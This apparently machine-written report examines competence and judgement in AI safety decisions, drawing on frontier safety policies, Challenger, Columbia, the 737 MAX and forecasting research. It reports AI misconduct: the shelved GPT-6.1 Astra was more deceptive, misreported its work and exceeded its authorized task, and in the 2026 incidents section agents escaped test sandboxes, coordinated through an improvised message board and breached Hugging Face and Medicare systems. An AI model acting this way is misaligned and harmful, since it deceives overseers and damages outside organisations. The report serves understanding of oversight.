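# Competence for AI safety decisions beyond technical skill, and how to assess it

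## What are AI safety decisions, and who makes them?

In this report, a safety decision is a decision to train, release, restrict, pause or withdraw an AI system, or to accept the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. Companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, repeatedly have to decide whether a model is safe enough to keep training, to let staff use, or to release to the public, and with what restrictions if they release it.

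Most large developers have written down in advance how they will make these decisions. Twelve had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

The policies leave a great deal to people's judgment, however. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same number of policies against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Thresholds often rest on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition, so someone has to decide what those words mean for a particular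 model at a particular time. The scores rate only written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests.

### The people and their competence

The decision-maker is the person with authority to take a safety decision and answer for it. A reviewer works inside the company, examines the evidence and advises the decision-maker. An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the company that tests its models or examines its safety practices (often called an "auditor" in laws). These roles require different abilities. A reviewer who misses a flaw in a test has failed, even if the release turns out well. The decision-maker has to weigh the review, and can do that badly even when the review is flawless. Independent evaluators depend on what the company lets them see, so they also have to notice and report what is missing.

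Competence is the ability to do a defined task to a stated standard, repeatedly and in real conditions. It includes knowledge, skill, experience and behaviour. A qualification does not prove competence, though people often treat it as proof. A doctorate in machine learning shows only that a university once judged someone's research good enough, not that the person will notice, the evening before a launch, that a team ran a key test on an old version of the model. Experience is not proof either, because someone who approves releases for ten years may learn very little if nobody ever finds out which of them came close to disaster. Authority is the right to decide, and a company can appoint someone to a role that carries it even if they lack competence, qualifications and experience.

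Assessments of competence vary in validity, the degree to which they measure or predict what they should. Researchers often report validity as a correlation between people's scores and a later measure of their performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. At a correlation of 0.4, the scores account for only 16% of the variation in later performance (0.4 squared).

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same person the same rating. If one interviewer rates a candidate excellent and another rates the same answers weak, the rating depends as much on the interviewer as on the candidate. Assessors who agree may share a mistake, but disagreement limits how valid their ratings can be. In the standard theory of test scores, a rating with a reliability of 0.5 cannot have a correlation above about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with anything else.

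Much of what these people assess is presented as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues explain, the argument is typically that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. A reader needs to know which of these claims the case depends on, because strong evidence that a model cannot build a weapon doesn't address the concern that it misreports its own actions.

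### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI staff run automated tests on each covered model and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of reviewers, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how severe harm could come about, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

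The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go or no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation; in OpenAI's wording, the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so the reviewers depend on the person they advise for their seats. Within OpenAI, only the board of directors can reverse Leadership's decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information. Any employee can raise concerns about a breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

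OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but says the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It repeats this phrase in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. There OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that the model had crossed it, because it could not rule this out. That is a sensible rule, but somebody must still judge when the evidence is good enough to rule out a crossing.

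These rules are changing. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework on May 28, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, keeps the same bodies in place and adds a safety review before a model may advance from research to internal use, and from internal use to the public. Its wording on who reviews is looser, though, saying that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group without specifying how many must be.

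Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, provides for Risk Reports and for outside experts to review them, with rules on how Anthropic selects those experts and what access they get. Through version 2.2, the policy also committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect part of Anthropic's board, has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, along with a right to regular briefings. These powers can affect the quality of the evidence, but they don't allow the trust to veto a release.

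Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0 in METR's comparison) is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm through misuse, automated AI research or misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing something its developers did not intend). The levels mark when the company needs to make a safety decision. Stelling and colleagues found the industry's policies weak on who makes such decisions. Across the twelve policies, they judged it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic's policy documented an executive risk officer in detail. Policies from G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar, but Google DeepMind's did not. The assessment predates the rewrites of 2026, and its general criticism does not apply well to OpenAI, which names its final decision-maker.

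Independent evaluators have no vote at OpenAI, but some can publish their findings, within limits. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026. Apollo is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team is to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

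### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, as a model that could handle longer and harder tasks with less human help. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not do so, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found two kinds of fault. The model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also reports an improvement, which is that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving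 up when a task gets hard. This improvement and the overstepping are plausibly connected, because a model that gives up less readily may also stop less readily at the limits of its permission.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, according to Rai, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done. The press reports attribute the decision itself to the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it belonged to Altman or somebody he had designated. This matters for assessing competence because the person who explains a decision well may not be the person who made it.

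Jain said that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report, in the *Wall Street Journal*, did not identify the evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard, or whether OpenAI set that standard before it saw the results. People inside the company knew more, but they still had to infer from tests how the model would behave with millions of users, who will ask for things that no tester thought of.

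OpenAI was also under pressure from timing, since it announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, the natural stage for a new model. The company was competing with Anthropic for business customers, and by the time a successor appeared it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. But it had less need for another release because it had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and added two more models to that line the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A bad release would also have done it more harm than usual after a summer in which its agents had broken into outside systems. There were therefore commercial considerations on both sides, but none of this shows that they decided the matter.

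Evidence from GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that came out nearly two months later, does not settle whether OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. According to the card, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The fault may have become milder, stronger safeguards may have made up for it, or OpenAI may have changed its standard, and the comparison cannot show which. The card also records more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model more often showed that it recognised a test as a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good results are weaker evidence, including the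 results one would use to compare the two models.

GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, so nobody will ever observe what it would have done in public. Even a release would have given only limited evidence about whether releasing it was a good decision. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm in its first year. The people who release it will look right 19 times out of 20, and they may well conclude that their judgement is good. This also makes it hard to validate a test of decision-makers, because validation requires comparing test scores with a later measure of performance. For AI safety decisions, the outcome may arrive late, depend on luck, or never be observed.

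Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for what he calls a "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. His objection is about who should have the authority to decide. If a regulator took over, its officials would face the same unfinished tests and the same lack of feedback afterwards, so they would need the same competence.

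Knowing how the tests work is clearly one of those things. But an engineer who could have rerun every evaluation of GPT-6.1 Astra and explained every source of error would still have had to decide how to weigh persistence against candour, and to tell colleagues the day before a conference. What could that engineer still lack?

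## What do Challenger, Columbia, the 737 MAX and recent AI incidents show about judgement?

In January 1986, engineers who knew the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets about as well as anybody advised against launching it. Their own company overruled them, and the seven people on board died the next morning. The record of who said what is unusually full for a decision of this kind, which makes it a good case for studying what a technically able group can lack.

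### Challenger: the night before the launch

NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to hold back hot gas. The forecast for the launch on January 28 was 26 degrees Fahrenheit (about −3°C), and no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53 degrees (about 12°C). The evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a call with managers at the launch site in Florida and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, and explained why the forecast worried them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned people on both sides of the call and printed long excerpts from their testimony.

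Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, argued that a cold O-ring is harder and takes longer to press into the gap it has to close. Gas could then get past the first ring, and by that time the backup ring might no longer seal either. His main evidence came from the 53-degree flight in January 1985. He had inspected the joints afterwards and found jet-black grease between the rings, over an arc of 110 degrees in one booster and 80 in the other. When somebody on the call objected that a flight at 75 degrees had leaked too, Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more. When people asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying to get better data since October.

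Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch below 53 degrees. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, disputed the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, opened by saying that they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs again. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers (Mason,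 Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) made the decision among themselves, and at about eleven o'clock Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

Lund told the Presidential Commission why he had changed his mind. For years Marshall had made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening Thiokol's people were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't do it. "I should have detected that, but I did not," he said. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have met that standard. Five of the joints held on the flight that killed the crew, so a proof that cold joints fail would have been wrong about most of the joints on Challenger.

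Lund knew the engineering, but by his own account he lacked the ability to notice, under pressure, that the question had changed from whether the boosters were safe to whether anyone could show that they weren't.

However, the technical analysis was incomplete. The people on the call compared only the flights with seal damage, and temperature made no obvious difference among those. Investigators later counted all the earlier flights and found heat damage to the O-rings on only four of the 21 launches at 61 degrees or warmer, but on every launch below 61. NASA and Thiokol already had those records, and a simple chart of them would probably have helped Boisjoly more than further argument.

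We can be about as sure of the order of events as testimony allows, because people with opposing interests agree on most of it. The motive of Thiokol's managers is less certain. The Presidential Commission concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. Lund's testimony is much stronger evidence that the burden of proof had been reversed than that the managers wanted to please a customer.

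Another failure was that the O-ring concern did not reach the shuttle programme manager or the launch director. After a first, shorter call that afternoon, Judson Lovingood of Marshall thought that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested bringing in more senior people. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought the same call had raised some questions, and he decided not to take the matter higher. Late that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about recovery ships in rough seas. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy still maintained before the Commission that he had no need to, since NASA had no launch rule on joint temperature and managers at his level had resolved the issue. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, replied that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours over whether a wing would fall off, he would at least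 mention it to the pilot. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known, though that is easy to say after an accident.

### Columbia: the photographs nobody took

Seventeen years after the Challenger accident, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during the launch on January 16, 2003. NASA had about two weeks to examine the damaged shuttle while it was in orbit. Photo analysts noticed the strike on film the next morning, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. The film did not show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, and several engineers wanted military satellites to photograph it.

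Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, used e-mails that NASA released under the Freedom of Information Act to trace these requests. The leader of the mission management team knew of none of the three. An engineer had made one informally, and NASA officially withdrew it. A senior official at headquarters also turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. (Furniss, reporting testimony to Congress by the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, describes an offer from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency instead.) Columbia broke up on re-entry on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

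According to Wald and Schwartz, the requests lapsed without the mission's leader ever considering them. The engineers failed to turn their worry into a question that someone in authority had to answer, and the leader did not find out what they wanted. Both were failures of communication and had little to do with a lack of technical knowledge about foam or wings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* recounts that the shuttle's designers had considered foam loss dangerous from the start, because parts of the heat shield were so soft that a light press of a thumbnail marked them. The engineers in 2003 lacked one fact, the condition of this particular wing, and they knew how to ask for it.

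The breakdown is hard to dispute because the evidence comes from e-mails written during the flight, which are more reliable than memories collected after it. Its consequences are less clear, and Gehman told Congress that nobody knew whether the pictures would have changed the outcome. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the decisions of managers and engineers "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic in nature", but that judgement deserves some caution because the board knew how the flight had ended.

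### The 737 MAX: certifying your employer's aircraft

At NASA, the people with doubts at least worked for the side that shared them. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, puts some people in a more awkward position by authorising employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs against its rules on its behalf. These "authorised representatives" owe the FAA an honest judgement, but the manufacturer pays their salary.

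Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. A House of Representatives committee then investigated how the aircraft had passed certification. According to AirInsight, the committee documented several instances in which Boeing's representatives failed to give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer, including some in which a representative had raised concerns inside the company.

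One of Boeing's test pilots needed more than ten seconds in a simulator to diagnose and respond to MCAS acting on its own, as Business Jet Traveler reported from the committee's findings. That should have worried people, because federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing had no duty to share the result and did not share it.

The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about potential undue pressure on the company's representatives, according to a government audit that Claims Journal (2020) cites. Such letters open an inquiry and do not prove that Boeing applied pressure. The chapter on production pressure in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* covers a countdown clock and a 2016 survey on undue pressure. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, according to the committee's announcement, *After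 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Readers may therefore discount some of the report's adjectives, but they have little reason to discount the simulator result.

The missing capacity here was independence, which in practice meant telling the regulator what one's employer would rather keep quiet. But the MAX is weaker evidence than Challenger that people had the knowledge they needed and lacked judgement. The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, as well as a lack of openness by Boeing's management and poor oversight by the FAA. Better judgement by the representatives would not have corrected an assumption they shared.

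### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies test how well their models can break into computer systems, and they try to do this in closed environments where the models cannot reach real systems. In 2026 several of these environments failed to contain the models. After OpenAI's case became public, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations during evaluations dating back to April that staff had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

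A wrong setting is a technical mistake. It becomes a failure of judgement if somebody relies on the isolation without having it checked, or carries on after seeing signs that it has failed. The breaches alone do not show which of these happened at Anthropic, so this case supports little more than a suspicion of poor judgement.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. The company has published a good deal about the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. According to Axios, the responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and the on-call staff decided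 that the evaluation did not need to stop.

The agents' activity then knocked out an internal service on July 4. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, after which the evaluations resumed. Two groups inside the company had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident, who were deciding whether to restart, did not know about it or what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

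OpenAI says that it did not yet understand the wider implications of what its agents were doing, which is believable, since hardly anyone had dealt with such a thing before. But the staff did not need to understand the implications to stop the evaluation. On June 27 they knew that agents meant to be working separately were communicating and moving through the network. If they asked whether they had a good enough reason to halt the evaluation, they put the burden of proof on stopping, as Thiokol's managers did in 1986. Their actual reasoning is not public, so this is an inference.

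OpenAI's new rules fit that reading. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. OpenAI had made another decision earlier, in calmer conditions, not to run its existing systems for monitoring models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

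OpenAI is the only source for nearly all of this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That excludes the late-May sighting, the decision of June 27 and the response of July 5. OpenAI's technical report says that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its blog post of the same day says "should have".

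In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to decide when to tell the victim. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review that covered billions of runs. OpenAI notified the agency responsible, Services Australia, on September 10, at least 29 days after learning of the incident, by writing to an address meant for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes these dates from e-mails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

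Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people. He now thought it better to inform them even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's e-mail.

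That admission makes the delay worse, because Services Australia had no other prompt to check its systems. OpenAI's staff seem to have treated "what exactly happened?" and "should we warn them?" as a single question, although a warning needs much less evidence than a finding. In August, they had the technical knowledge they needed to give a warning.

The dates are reliable because they come from documents. The explanation is less certain, because Kwon was speaking for a company in trouble, and a wish to put off bad news would produce the same four-week delay as a wish to get the facts right. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. His own government was also slow. Nobody at Services Australia picked up the e-mail for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach his office and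 the national cyber security authorities.

### If the organisation was at fault, what can a person change?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had followed the rules of an organisation whose idea of normal had slowly shifted. She rejected the explanations that they had missed something or knowingly gambled with lives. Each time the crew returned safely despite damaged O-rings, NASA and Thiokol found reasons to accept a little more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from their own standard as ordinary because nothing bad has followed from it yet. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* compares her account with others of the teleconference.

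Much of the testimony fits. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint because of seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. The project did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich received no anomaly reports about it. Even Boisjoly, the hero of most accounts, had accepted some damage. The chart he showed that evening came from an earlier presentation explaining why it was all right to keep flying under normal conditions.

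Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, reaches a similar conclusion in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by treating safety as a problem of control. Laws, company rules, procedures and equipment constrain a hazard, and accidents happen when these constraints are missing or weak, or when news of their weakness does not reach someone who can act. On this approach, an investigator who finds a human error should go on to ask why the action looked reasonable at the time. In the OpenAI case, the investigator would ask what authority the on-call staff had to stop a run, and who had told them what the message board meant.

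The official inquiries blamed both managers and the organisation. NASA's history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, records that the Challenger investigators held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. The investigators also criticised the review system. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board came closer to Vaughan's view, writing that NASA lost both shuttles partly because its organisational system had failed. Vaughan worked with that board, so its agreement is not independent support for her theory. The Columbia accident itself is better support, because if the only problem in 1986 had been poor judgement by a few managers, new managers should have fixed it.

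I think the organisational view is mostly right about this, which limits what assessing individuals can achieve. Jesse Moore, the top NASA official in the decision to launch Challenger, did not know about the engineers' objections or the six waivers. He could have had superb judgement and still approved the launch. The same is true of the leaders at OpenAI on July 5, unless they were the sort of people who ask who else has seen something odd.

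But Thiokol's managers were in a different position. They had heard the objection from the people best placed to make it, and Hardy had just said that he would not launch against their advice. If they had stood by Lund's first recommendation, the launch would very probably not have gone ahead that morning. Vaughan can explain why they gave way, but that doesn't mean anyone in their place would have. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, had the same employer and the same customer, but he kept arguing for a delay after his company had reversed itself. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, and they replied that it was not his concern. Individual differences between Lund and McDonald therefore mattered, but of the two, only Lund had any power over the launch.

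People also shape the organisation. Someone at OpenAI had to write the 30-minute rule, and such a rule lets a responder with ordinary confidence stop an evaluation that previously took unusual confidence to stop. If Leveson is right, the most valuable competence a decision-maker can have may be noticing that the sixth waiver looks like the first five and changing the procedure before an emergency.

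Disasters provide limited evidence about judgement, however, because investigators rarely hold inquiries when managers overrule a worried engineer and the flight goes well. These cases therefore cannot show how often that happens, or whether the people who resist are better judges than their colleagues or merely more cautious. A manager who refused every launch to which any engineer objected would have been right about Challenger, but might have been wrong about many other flights. Distinguishing good judgement from caution requires a long record of a person's judgements, including their warnings about dangers that never came.

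## How can sound judgement under uncertainty be recognised and taught?

Long experience gives some people very good judgement but gives others only confidence. Psychologists argued for decades about which outcome is more common. Gary Klein found that fire commanders usually chose a sound course of action at once, without comparing it with any other. In the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He learned from the training school's figures that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain.

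Kahneman and Klein later set out to find where they disagreed, and found surprisingly little disagreement. They concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular and the expert has had enough practice in it, with prompt and clear feedback. An environment is regular if some signs reliably indicate what will happen next. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. People who pick individual stocks do not work in a regular environment, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

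An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. People feel confident when their information is consistent, but weak information can also be very consistent. Asking experts what they have practised on and how quickly they found out when they were wrong is therefore more useful than asking how sure they are.

### Does releasing AI models teach anyone to judge releases?

Release decisions meet neither condition well. The people who make them can use signs such as test scores, transcripts of a model misbehaving, and reports from red-teamers (people a company asks to attack its own model). But nobody knows whether a given score corresponds to the same amount of harm in the next model, which may have new abilities or may behave better because it recognises the test. Feedback is also scarce, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra showed, and even a busy developer makes perhaps a dozen major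 releases a year.

The feedback that does arrive can mislead. Kahneman and Klein call environments where this happens "wicked". Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who was often right that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he was giving them the disease. An uneventful release can also mislead a team about how well its tests work, much as safe flights led NASA to accept damaged O-rings.

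So a veteran's feeling that a model is fine to release deserves little weight. But a release decision contains many smaller judgements, and some of them have good feedback, such as whether an alert is a false alarm, whether a result will hold if another team repeats the test, or whether red-teamers will get past a new safeguard within a week. Someone who answers hundreds of such questions and learns the truth a few days later can become skilled at them. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in a job but not others, and they think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for instance, are good at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The danger is that a reviewer who is rightly confident about alerts becomes just as confident about whether the model is fine to release.

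If intuition is weak here, a fixed rule might do better. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgement with simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The formulas did well largely because they are consistent, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days. But building a good formula requires many similar past cases, a measurable outcome and stable conditions, and AI developers have little of any of these. A threshold fixed in advance can still make decisions more consistent, and it is harder to relax just before a launch, but someone has to use judgement to set it.

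### How to score a forecaster

If people write down probabilities before they know the answer, others can check their judgement. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the things she calls 90% likely will happen.

The Brier score is the most common way to score probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

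Suppose a reviewer makes ten forecasts at 90%, and seven of the events happen. Each of the seven adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the other three adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Her mean score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If she had said 70% each time, the same record would have given (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A person who knows nothing and answers 50% to everything also scores 0.25, so her overconfidence cost her everything that she knew. (Brier's original rule adds up the squared differences for the event happening and for it not happening, as *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* explains, which doubles all of these numbers.)

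Her miscalibration accounts for 0.04 of her score, which is the square of the 20-point gap between 90% and 70%. The remaining 0.21 arises because she gave every event the same probability and so did not distinguish those that would happen from those that wouldn't. Another reviewer makes twenty forecasts, saying 90% for ten events, of which nine happen, and 50% for the other ten, of which five happen. The overall rate is again 70% and he is perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.17. A decision-maker would much rather have him as an adviser than someone who answers 70% to every question, though that person would be perfectly calibrated too.

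Ten forecasts are far too few to judge someone's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten forecasts at 90% will see seven or fewer come true about 7% of the time, so in a group of thirty such people, roughly two would look badly overconfident through bad luck alone. The standard error of a hit rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of forecasts. If someone says 90% and the true rate is 80%, it takes 64 forecasts to bring the standard error down to 5 points, half the gap. Someone who makes one such forecast per monthly release would need more than five years to make that many.

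Asking more questions about each release helps only to a limited extent, because the outcomes tend to be correlated. If a model turns out much more capable than everyone thought, a dozen forecasts about it go wrong at once. With 20 questions per release and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, the usual correction multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. This raises the number from 64 to about 307, which requires about 15 releases.

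Small forecasting exercises are still worth running because they get people used to stating a number and finding out that it was wrong. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two rounds, with nine and eight questions, that the organisers offered to 17 public health registrars in England during the COVID-19 pandemic. If an employer used rounds of that size to rank staff, the ranking would mostly reflect luck.

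### What the best forecasters had in common

The largest test of whether forecasting is a skill was a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how IARPA funded five university groups to compete at predicting world events between 2011 and 2015. The groups could use any method, and the lowest Brier score won. The questions had definite answers, typically known within a year. One question, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013.

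The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped to run, won the tournament. It collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. The volunteers were unusually well educated. All had at least a bachelor's degree and more than two-thirds had further education, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Mellers and her colleagues also ran experiments within the tournament, randomly assigning forecasters to conditions such as training or working in teams.

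In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the project's researchers analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. People who did well early tended to keep doing well, which would not happen if accuracy were mostly luck. The more accurate forecasters scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. They also spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often.

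Open-mindedness here means, roughly, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind when one finds it. It predicted forecasting accuracy beyond what intelligence and knowledge predicted, so it may be a competence that a technical interview would miss. A questionnaire is a risky way to measure it, because most applicants for a safety job can guess which answers sound open-minded. How often someone revises a forecast is harder to fake, but it doesn't measure character alone, because a person who updates the day before a question closes has more information than one who last answered months earlier.

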